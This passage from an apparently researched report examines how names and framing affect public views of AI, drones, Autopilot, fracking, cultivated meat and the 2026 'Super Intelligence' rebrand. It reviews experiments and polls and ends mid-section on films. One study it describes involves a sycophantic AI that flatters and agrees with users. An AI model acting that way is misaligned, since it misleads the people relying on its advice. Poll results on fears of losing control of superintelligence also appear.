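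If names matter mainly because people lack other information, their effects should shrink once people learn more. The results for the 13 tasks in the first British experiment are consistent with this. But in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), a difference persisted after people had used a system for a while.

They ran three experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. In the first, 286 people predicted students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a forecasting system. Half were told that it was an "AI" system and half that it was "algorithmic". Both groups saw the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in round six, when the system was off by more than 20%. After every round, participants saw the correct answer and rated their confidence in the system from 0% to 100%. In the later experiments,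 657 and 561 people predicted prices instead of grades.

| Forecasting task | Trust in "AI" after the error | Trust in "algorithmic" system after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 67% | 57% |
| Stock prices, second experiment | 66% | 59% |
| Cryptocurrency prices, second experiment | 68% | 65% |
| Stock prices, third experiment | 65% | 60% |

All the gaps except the one for cryptocurrency were statistically significant. The standardized gap (d) was about 0.3 for stocks in the second experiment and 0.2 in the third. The gap remained after six more rounds of good forecasts. When the systems forecast student grades, trust in the "AI" system rose by about 2.4 points per round after the error, compared with 1.6 for the "algorithmic" one.

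Candrian and Scherer attribute this to beliefs about whether the error would happen again. On a seven-point scale, participants rated a repeat 1.1 points more likely with the algorithmic system, and those who expected a repeat were less satisfied. People were apparently more forgiving of a system that might learn from its mistakes.

But participants also read that the AI system was self-learning or that the algorithmic system followed fixed rules, and a check confirmed that they had understood this. The two groups therefore believed different things about how the system worked, and it is reasonable to expect software that learns to repeat fewer errors. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge that people may have responded to the descriptions instead of the terms. The descriptions probably also explain why "AI" did better than "algorithmic" here, while the call center participants trusted "an algorithm"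 more than "artificial intelligence".

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this reading. In five studies, 1,167 participants with money at stake relied more on an algorithm when it carried a "learning" label. Because the noun stayed the same, a liking for the term "AI" cannot explain the preference. A company could still exploit this preference through "AI washing", which means calling simple rule-based software AI, and customers would then expect the software to improve when it cannot.

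More information reduced some of the differences Candrian and Scherer found. In the third experiment, half of the participants received a brief explanation of the error. The explanation did not affect trust immediately afterwards, but trust in the algorithmic system then recovered faster, and the gap in overall satisfaction disappeared. The evidence for their other remedy, pointing out that the task is difficult, is weaker. The gap in trust was smaller for cryptocurrency prices, which are harder to predict, than for stock prices, but this difference was not significant, although the corresponding difference in satisfaction was.

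### When people can judge the answers themselves

A label can affect how people read a chatbot's answers, even when they have the answers in front of them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (July 2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They considered advice labelled "human" more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labelled "AI". The label had no effect on how easy they found the advice to understand. This is plausible, because readers can judge for themselves whether a text is clear, but not whether its author cares or knows medicine.

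This experiment compares AI with a person, which is a bigger change than replacing one technical term with another. Readers have good reasons to care whether a doctor or a machine wrote the advice. The effects were still small, so the effect of changing "AI" to "algorithm" in the same text is probably no larger.

The AI label had even less effect in a live conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them, about a real dilemma in their own relationships. Some saw no label and others saw a basic notice that the system was AI. The notice changed none of the measured perceptions, including trust, objectivity and the quality of the answers (every d was smaller than 0.08). With about 650 people per group, the margin of error is around 0.11, which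 rules out anything but a small effect.

People may now learn from experience what they once learned from the label, but most people in 2026 would also recognize a chatbot without being told, so an "AI" label would give them no new information. In the same experiment, labels that did add information had small effects. A warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations, and a warning about its impact lowered it by 0.16. Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for by the system.

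## What did new names do for earlier technologies?

Companies and campaigners argued over what to call new technologies long before AI products became common. Drone manufacturers wanted journalists to stop saying "drone", and start-ups that grow meat from animal cells could not agree on what to call it. Researchers have tested several of these names, sometimes on much larger samples than those used to test terms for AI. The names of driver-assistance systems are especially useful to study because researchers can compare what drivers infer from a name with what the system can do.

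### A warming planet or a changing one

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, ran an experiment with 2,267 US adults between April and June 2009. The participants belonged to an online panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and were varied but not representative. Half read that the world's temperature "may have been going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The other half read that it may have been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". Everyone then rated whether this had been happening on a seven-point scale from "definitely has not" to "definitely has".

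| Group | Believed in "global warming" | Believed in "climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Others | 68.3% | 77.1% |

The figures include people who were unsure but leaned toward believing it. The wording changed Republicans' answers by 16 points and Democrats' hardly at all, so the gap between the parties was 43 points with one wording and 26 with the other. The differences for Independents and others were not statistically significant, but these groups were small. The margin of error for the 514 Independents is about eight points, so an effect half the size of the one among Republicans could have gone undetected.

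Schuldt and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. "Global warming" implies rising temperatures, which a cold winter seems to contradict, while "climate change" fits unusual weather of any kind. "Global warming" is also more strongly associated with human causes, which many conservatives doubted. Partisan think tanks also used the terms differently. Nine of 12 conservative ones had more web pages mentioning "global warming" than "climate change", while ten of 14 liberal ones had more mentioning "climate change". This may have been deliberate, but page counts cannot establish that.

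However, the experiment changed the question as well as the name. Someone can consistently believe that the world's temperature has been "changing" without believing that it has been "going up", because the first claim is weaker. Some of the 16 points may therefore be a reasonable response to a different question. Schuldt and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms technically refer to different things, but doubt that this explains much, since education made no difference to the effect. That argument is weak, because people don't need any particular education to notice the difference between "going up" and "changing".

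Later experiments comparing "global warming" and "climate change" have given seemingly inconsistent results, but researchers have not always asked the same question. A term may affect whether people believe the temperature is rising without affecting how serious they think the problem is. In a national US experiment with about 5,000 adults, published in 2024, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that the newer, more urgent terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" were less familiar than the two older terms and did not make people more concerned.

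### Fracking and clean meat

Most Americans had an opinion about climate change by 2009, but many knew little about fracking when researchers began asking about it. Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Climate Access' *"Fracking" controversy and communication* summarizes a US survey in which 39% of respondents had heard nothing about fracking, 9% had heard a lot, and 58% had no opinion.

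Clarke, Hart and colleagues (2015), in *Public opinion on energy development*, asked a national sample of 1,000 Americans about either "fracking" or "shale oil or gas development". People asked about "fracking" had more negative thoughts, including more about the environment, and supported it less. Energy researchers have since disputed how much the word matters.

"Fracking" names the method, while "shale oil or gas development" names the product and adds the pleasant word "development". Some people who read the longer phrase may not have realized that the development involved fracking. The gap in support therefore can't show whether "fracking" made people too negative or the longer phrase made them too positive.

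Meat grown from animal cells was even less familiar, since no shop sold it when Bryant and Barnett published *What's in a name?* (2019). They randomly gave 185 people one of four names for it: "clean meat", "cultured meat", "animal-free meat" or "lab-grown meat". According to Faunalytics' *(In Vitro) Meat By Any Other Name*, participants wrote down four words they associated with the name, and later said how likely they were to buy or eat the product. People given the name "clean meat" had more favorable attitudes toward the product and were more willing to eat it than people given "lab-grown meat".

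With about 46 people per name, a comparison between two names has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Only fairly large differences can reach significance in such a small study, so those that do are likely to be overestimates. Stated willingness to eat a product that was not on sale is also a poor guide to what people would buy.

The word associations are more informative because some of them were wrong. Quartz reports that "lab-grown" made people imagine health threats, "animal-free" made most people think of a vegan product, and "cultured" reminded some of cured or pickled meat. So both the least appealing name and one of the more appealing ones could mislead. Mistaking "animal-free meat" for a vegan product could be dangerous for people allergic to chicken, since meat grown from chicken cells contains the same proteins that cause their reactions.

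FoodNavigator-USA's *'Cultivated' meat could be the most-consumer-friendly term for cell-cultured meat* (2019) describes later research by the food consultancy Mattson and the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. They favored "cultivated meat" over "clean meat", which implies that ordinary meat is dirty, and over the more neutral "cell-based meat", which shoppers disliked. The institute wanted the product to succeed, so it had reason to look for an attractive name. Researchers who later drew up criteria for food labels also considered whether a name would warn people with allergies and avoid disparaging either conventional or cultivated meat. These criteria ruled out both "clean" and "lab-grown".

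### The harmless word "drone"

Many in the drone industry also avoided the word "drone" because they feared it would make people think of military strikes. The Federal Aviation Administration and the US Army used "unmanned aircraft systems" instead (Clifford, 2014).

In *A Drone by Any Other Name*, PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested whether the name used for drones affected support for their use. They recruited 877 Americans through Mechanical Turk, 576 in late 2014 and 301 in late 2015. Participants read a short definition and then a scenario about the use of "drones", "aerial robots", "unmanned aerial vehicles" or "unmanned aerial systems". The researchers also varied who would use the aircraft, what for, how far computers would control them, and whether the text stressed gaining benefits or preventing harm. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

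| Change to the scenario | Effect on support, in points |
|---|---|
| "Unmanned aerial systems" instead of "drones" | −0.18 (not significant) |
| "Unmanned aerial vehicles" instead of "drones" | +0.04 (not significant) |
| "Aerial robots" instead of "drones" | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Gaining benefits instead of preventing harm | −0.23 |
| A business instead of the government | −0.26 |
| Economic instead of environmental use | −0.58 |
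| Security instead of environmental use | −1.36 |

The purpose of the aircraft mattered far more than the name the survey used for them. The margin of error for each name is about 0.29 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect of the name but not a small one. Telling people that computers alone would control the aircraft made no significant difference either.

The same team kept repeating the survey and eventually found a small effect of the name. PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, pooled six American samples with 7,262 participants in total. Support was highest for "drones" and about 0.17 points lower for "unmanned aerial vehicles" and "unmanned aerial systems", the opposite of what the industry had feared. The name accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in support. When the researchers analyzed the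 samples separately, the effect appeared only in those from 2018 and 2019.

Familiarity may explain why "drone" did no harm. In the first two surveys, 92% of participants had heard of drones, but only 59% had heard of unmanned aerial vehicles and 37% of unmanned aerial systems. Journalists were also using "drone" for aircraft that deliver packages or take photographs, so the word may have lost some of its military associations.

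The name did change what people worried about. In 2016, the researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,089 people to list their hopes and concerns. Of those who read "drone", 52% mentioned privacy, compared with 24% to 30% for the other names. Only 11% mentioned reliability, compared with 28% to 30% for the other names. Asking only about overall support can hide this change, because more worry about spying and less about crashes can leave average support almost unchanged.

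### Autopilot and its rivals

Whether a driver can safely let go of the wheel comes much closer to having a correct answer than whether to support drones or eat clean meat, which are questions without one. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. Teoh worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers.

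The survey covered five systems that control both steering and speed but need the driver to watch the road at all times. Each participant answered questions about two of them, chosen at random, and heard only their names. The names were "Autopilot" (Tesla), "Super Cruise" (Cadillac), "ProPilot Assist" (Nissan), "Driving Assistant Plus" (BMW) and "Traffic Jam Assist" (Audi and Acura).

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of at least 15 points is much larger than chance would explain. More people also thought they could safely read, text or talk on a cellphone with "Autopilot" than with the other systems, and 6% thought they could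 take a nap, compared with 3% for the others.

Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", so the 48% who thought it was safe to let go of the wheel were mistaken. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers when they let go, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Yet only 27% thought that letting go was safe with "Super Cruise", according to the car news site InsideEVs. Drivers were therefore most confident about the wrong system, which is a clear case of distortion, meaning that a framing moved people's judgments away from the best available evidence.

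Tesla objected, correctly, that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot. Few participants had driven a car with any such system. But people also form expectations before they buy or borrow a car, and the survey is good evidence about those expectations. A better objection is that many participants probably recognized "Autopilot" as Tesla's product, even though the interviewers did not mention the company. Their answers may therefore reflect years of news coverage and advertising as well as the word itself.

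The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) avoided this problem by inventing two names for one system. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., none of whom had driven with such a system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from training materials that emphasized its capabilities, while the others learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway in a car equipped with Super Cruise.

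The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to wrongly believe that the system could detect a construction worker standing in the road. On the highway, these drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly returned control to them. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. This is rare evidence that framing can change behavior as well as survey answers, but the name and the emphasis changed together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown.

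Regular use seems to create overconfidence even without a suggestive name. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted.

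In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department gave Tesla 60 days to act on "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its license (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

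Tesla nevertheless sued in February 2026 to reverse the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that the company disputes whether the department proved its case about consumers. The judge had written that the department could act against deceptive advertising without evidence that it had deceived anyone. The decision therefore gives legal support to the concern about the names but adds no new evidence about what drivers believe.

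Buyers have had less success with a class action claiming that Tesla misled them into thinking its cars could fully drive themselves. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court ruled this way because it found no proof that the buyers had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. It did not decide whether the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

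### The missing word "nuclear"

People who think names matter often mention magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Scientists originally called the technique nuclear magnetic resonance because it detects signals from atomic nuclei. It does not expose patients to the kind of radiation people associate with nuclear weapons or power plants. According to the usual story, doctors dropped "nuclear" in the early 1980s because it frightened patients.

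The name did change, and concern about patients is a plausible motive. Radiologists may also have had a professional motive, since "nuclear" could suggest that the scanners belonged in departments of nuclear medicine. The claim that the new name calmed patients is the weakest part of the story, which is better evidence of what doctors expected patients to feel. There seems to be no experiment from the time that compared patients' reactions to the two names, and MRI became common for medical reasons unrelated to its name.

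### When names made a difference

A lack of settled opinion helps explain several of these results. Few people knew much about fracking or cell-grown meat. The same explanation may also apply to the climate experiment, where nearly half of Democrats but fewer than a quarter of Republicans chose "definitely has" or "definitely has not". Republicans were therefore less certain on average, as well as more skeptical, so a change of wording could more easily push them across the middle of the scale.

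But unfamiliarity alone does not make a name affect support. Most participants in the first drone surveys had never heard of "unmanned aerial systems", and the term still made no significant difference to their support. They had read a definition and knew who would use the aircraft and why, whereas people in the driver survey had only the name to judge by. Similarly, in the British experiments on terms for AI, large differences between names disappeared when people rated specific tasks.

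The evidence that names influence people by signaling a political side is weaker than it looks. Only the climate experiment found a clear difference between parties, and its wording changed the claim as well as the name. Republicans may have heard "global warming" as their opponents' term, but conservative think tanks used it more than liberal ones did. The term may instead have made a stronger claim that was easier to doubt, which would explain the results at least as well.

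The evidence that names affect beliefs is strongest for names that imply a capability, because "Autopilot" changed beliefs that researchers could check. The size of the effect is also easier to interpret than a shift in support. If a name makes drivers 15 percentage points more likely to think they can let go of the wheel, a plainer name could prevent some dangerous mistakes. It would not prevent all of them, since up to a third of drivers made the same judgment about systems with "Assist" in their names.

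These cases suggest that replacing a familiar term for an AI system with a technical one will probably have little effect on overall support, especially when people know what the system is for. But researchers who measure only support could miss important effects, because a new name might leave support unchanged while making people worry more about privacy and less about whether the system works.

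## Does the word "superintelligence" raise concern?

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI companies and researchers already used "superintelligence", usually written as one word, only for AI that surpasses the best humans. The term therefore has a new official meaning in the United States, which covers all AI, and an older, much narrower one.

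Polls have found that majorities oppose building superintelligence, in the older sense of the word. They can't show whether the government's new name makes people more worried about chatbots and other existing systems, because they were about a different technology.

### From three polls to an executive order

News reports differ on which names Trump considered, mainly because he ran at least three polls on his social network, Truth Social. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) covers the first two, neither of which included "Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a later poll.

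| Poll | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 19 | Superior, Extreme or Supreme Intelligence | Trump withdrew "Supreme" |
| September 20 | Superior or Extreme Intelligence | "Superior" narrowly ahead after an hour |
| After September 22 | Super or Superior Intelligence | "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes |

Some of Trump's religious supporters had objected to "Supreme Intelligence" because they felt only God deserved the description. Trump said the option was losing, probably because it reminded people of the Supreme Court. Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, names "supreme" and "superior" as the alternatives to "super". Trump suggested both, but withdrew "Supreme" before "Super" appeared in a poll.

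The votes are poor evidence of what the public prefers, because Truth Social users chose whether to take part and none of the three polls had an option to keep "artificial intelligence".

Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on September 22, saying that it sounded much better and that "the use of the word artificial makes intelligence fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). On September 29, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

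The order gives accuracy as its main reason for the new term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order as saying that current systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The order also says that these systems do more than imitate human intelligence, and that they help people achieve what was previously impossible.

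The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

The order also takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter seems to qualify because it predicts which emails are unwanted, and the definition doesn't require software to surpass human abilities.

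Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the president's science adviser had 60 days to submit proposed legislation defining the term. The draft was therefore due on November 28. Some reports said that a new definition was due within the 60 days, which is only partly right because Congress would have to pass the legislation before the law changed. On December 6, Giella was still using the old definition to explain the government's term.

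### Who uses the new name?

Federal agencies switched gradually from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks public announcements, counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov on October 2. On October 8, Trump called people who kept using the old term "THE ENEMY", although his White House had not dropped it, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). By October 29, AI.gov was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI" anywhere.

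In December, Giella found officials mostly complying but some agencies still mixing the terms. A State Department page describes Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The order set no date for the switch, so the mixed usage isn't necessarily defiance.

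Other officials refused openly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence, which would preserve the term's older meaning.

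The order does not bind companies. Meta and Elon Musk have used the new term, but an industry lobbyist told the news agency AFP that companies would probably use it when they had to, such as when communicating with the administration.

A year earlier, another of Trump's new names had failed to catch on quickly. On September 5, 2025, he authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense. Between September 30 and October 2, the pollster YouGov asked 1,131 US adults which name they were more likely to use. Miami Herald's *Department of War?* reports the results:

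| Group | "Department of Defense" | "Department of War" |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 72% | 18% |
| Republicans | 55% | 34% |

Less than four weeks had passed since the order, so more people may have adopted the name later. The order on AI also goes further, because it replaces the old term instead of adding a second one. But "AI" may be even harder to replace than "Department of Defense", since most people hear it from companies, journalists and friends much more often than from the government.

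A name can influence people who never use it, so the new term could still be effective or harmful even if adoption were slow. Slow adoption would mainly limit how often people hear the term.

The YouGov poll also found that 84% of those who said "Department of War" approved of Trump's handling of the military, compared with 27% of those who said "Department of Defense". If the choice between "AI" and "SI" becomes political in the same way, any difference in worry between people who use each term will reflect their politics more than the effect of the name.

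### Does "super" sound better or worse than "artificial"?

Trump thinks "artificial" undersells the technology by making it sound fake. But Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, argues in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP story, that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome". He believes the White House is concerned about a backlash against AI and data centers, but considers it wishful thinking to expect an inaccurate new name to reverse it.

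Trump and Dubé could both be right, because a name can make AI seem both more impressive and more dangerous. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence, whereas the old term suggested simulating it. Someone who takes the new name literally might expect better medical research and also wonder who could switch the AI system off. In the British experiment on ten terms, participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" but less controllable than a "computer". Adding the word "super" could make AI seem even more competent and even less controllable.

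In everyday English, though, "super" also means excellent. People who like a name may judge the technology less risky, as the affect heuristic predicts. Trump used both meanings on December 4, when he praised the technology as "super" and then added that "sometimes it might be too super".

In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, the writer David Litt (2026) raises another objection to the change, arguing that the usual language about AI already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little. If he is right, the new name drops the more useful word in the old one, since "artificial" at least reminds people that somebody built the system.

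Earlier research suggests the average effect of the name will be small when people know which technology it refers to. Many people already use chatbots, and they learn nothing about how well those chatbots work from a new official name. The effect could be larger for people who hear "Super Intelligence" without an explanation and assume the government means a new and more powerful technology.

Trump's association with the name makes its effect on the public harder to predict. In a Quinnipiac University poll that AFP cited in October 2026, 25% of voters were satisfied with Trump's approach to AI and 58% were dissatisfied. His supporters may like the name because he chose it, while his opponents may distrust it for the same reason. These reactions could cancel out in the average even if both were strong.

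### What polls on superintelligence have asked

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned a well-known early poll on superintelligence. YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

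PC Gamer reports this result as support for *preventing* superintelligence, but quotes the question as "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence". Someone who wants ten more years of safety research would support a delay without wanting permanent prevention. The 63% is therefore better evidence that voters wanted to delay superintelligence than that they wanted to prevent it permanently.

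The article also equates superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A person could welcome AGI and still oppose anything much more capable. Polls that use the two terms interchangeably cannot measure that difference in opinion.

In a more recent survey, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI in late September 2026, and defined it for them as a system that outsmarts people in almost every area, from science to strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. If companies did build it, 61% thought that humans would keep little or no control over it. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage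 points.

The 63% figure from 2023 concerns the aim of government regulation, while the 58% figure from 2026 concerns what companies should build, so the drop does not mean that opposition fell. Some people may dislike a company's plans but distrust government regulation even more.

Bryson Gillette also conducted its survey around the time of Trump's campaign for the name "super intelligence". Some respondents may have recently heard the term used for all AI, although the survey's definition should have reduced any confusion.

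Comparing these polls with polls about "AI" is even less reliable, because the technology in question differs as well as the word. Average support for "further development of artificial intelligence" was slightly positive in the data Jones collected up to May 2026, but the gap between that mild support and majority opposition to superintelligence doesn't show that the word itself reduces support. Someone who likes using a chatbot to summarize meetings can, without contradiction, oppose building a machine that outsmarts every human strategist.

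The definition itself gives people reasons to worry. Respondents who read that a system would be smarter than humans at strategy and persuasion might reasonably conclude that people would struggle to control it. Opposition might have been just as high if Bryson Gillette had given the same description but called the system "advanced AI".

Trump's order makes future polls harder to interpret unless pollsters define their terms. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A pollster who asks whether people support such a ban means superintelligence in the older sense, but under the government's definition the question would also cover spam filters. In telephone polls, respondents can't hear whether the term is spelled as one word or two.

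### How to separate the word from the technology

A survey experiment could test the name and the technology separately by randomly giving each respondent one of two names and one of two descriptions:

| Name | Description of existing AI | Description of AI smarter than humans at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | A | B |
| "Super Intelligence" | C | D |

If the letters stand for average concern in each group, C − A is the effect of the government's new name on worry about existing AI. This is the comparison that tests Dubé's prediction. Comparing an ordinary AI poll with a superintelligence poll is closer to D − A, which combines two effects:

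D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

B − A is the effect of describing a more capable technology, and D − B is the effect of the name once people know how capable the technology is. If concern were 50 in group A, 70 in group B and 72 in group D, the name would account for only two of the 22 points between A and D.

The experiment should also include two groups that see only a name, since people often hear a technology's name with no explanation. If these two groups differed but the groups given a description did not, that would suggest the name had changed what people thought the technology could do.

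Researchers should measure more than concern about the word "superintelligence." Testing Trump's claim would require asking whether the technology seems fake or impressive, and testing Dubé's would require asking about worry. Questions about capability and human control could help explain a change in either answer, and a question about a specific law would show whether the word affected policy support. Researchers should also ask respondents what they had pictured, but only after all the other questions.

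To separate the effect of the name from the effect of its link to Trump, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that his administration introduced it. If "Super Intelligence" raised concern among Democrats only when they knew this, the cause would be their view of Trump more than the sound of the word. But many people already know where the name came from, so researchers would also need to ask respondents whether they knew.

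Such an experiment would need a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.17, the difference Bingaman and colleagues found between a hopeful sentence and an alarming one, would require about 540 people per group. Changing one word will probably have a smaller effect than changing a whole sentence, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per group. Testing whether the effect differs by 0.1 between Democrats and Republicans would require about four times as many, nearly 6,300 people per name, even if the sample were split equally between the parties.

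Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment as people got used to the name. In the American drone surveys, the small effect of the name appeared only in 2018 and 2019, several years after the first survey. "Super Intelligence" may sound strange or alarming at first and ordinary later, especially if people mostly hear it in connection with products they already use.

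## Do films and science fiction make people more afraid of AI?

In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released long before most people had knowingly used AI, the computer HAL 9000 murders astronauts. Films like it may be one reason people say that AI frightens them. But the effect of a film is harder to test than the effect of a name, because people choose what they watch and may have seen the film decades ago. Researchers could more easily study two films about other dangers, one about nuclear war and one about climate change, because they could question people when the films came out.

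### Two disaster films and their audiences

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Before the broadcast, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organized viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence warned of public hysteria. Some doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to help any distressed viewers.

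Opinions on nuclear policy hardly changed. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change much. The one surprise was that people rallied behind President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the film seemed to criticize. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll, possibly from the same research, in which support for the freeze movement stayed the same. Polls in 1982 had already put support for a freeze as high as 80%, so the film had little room to raise it.

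*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports on households surveyed two weeks before the broadcast of the nuclear war film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking about nuclear war more and rated their chances of surviving one lower. They felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

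Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity also affected people who hadn't watched. This is reasonable, but other events in those weeks could also have changed everyone's answers, and US-Soviet relations were very tense. In a master's thesis, Powell notes that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film aired.

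Comparing people who watched a film with people who didn't will understate the film's influence if its publicity can reach both groups. This matters for AI because someone who has never seen *The Terminator* probably still knows that the robot is a killer.

There is little evidence on how long the effects lasted. Six months after the broadcast, journalists asked high school students in the New York and Chicago areas about the film. One said it had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in an upcoming vote. Another called it a "flop" that friends had discussed for a few days and then dropped.

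In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current and abruptly brings on an ice age. Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, compared Americans who had seen the film with those who had not, and found that the viewers were more worried about global warming. Some of them may have seen it because they were already worried. A grant summary on Grantome describes planned national surveys before, during and after the film's release, which would help to separate the film's effect from earlier differences between the two groups.

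In Britain, researchers surveyed 300 people at screenings in Norwich and held focus groups a month later. After the screenings, viewers were more concerned about climate change but thought its extreme effects less likely. German viewers also rated climate change as less probable after seeing the film, but they became more willing to act or to demand political action.

A sudden ice age is hard to believe, and seeing one on screen may have made viewers doubt more realistic warnings too. A frightening film can therefore raise concern about a danger while making it seem less likely. Films about robot armies might do the same for AI, which is a reason for researchers to ask people both how concerned they are and how likely they think the danger is.

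### Pictures of the Terminator

The surveys on AI and science fiction discussed here took place between about 2018 and December 2022. All but the last came before ChatGPT's release, when few people had knowingly used AI.

Bingaman and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults between March 17 and 27, 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a second read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

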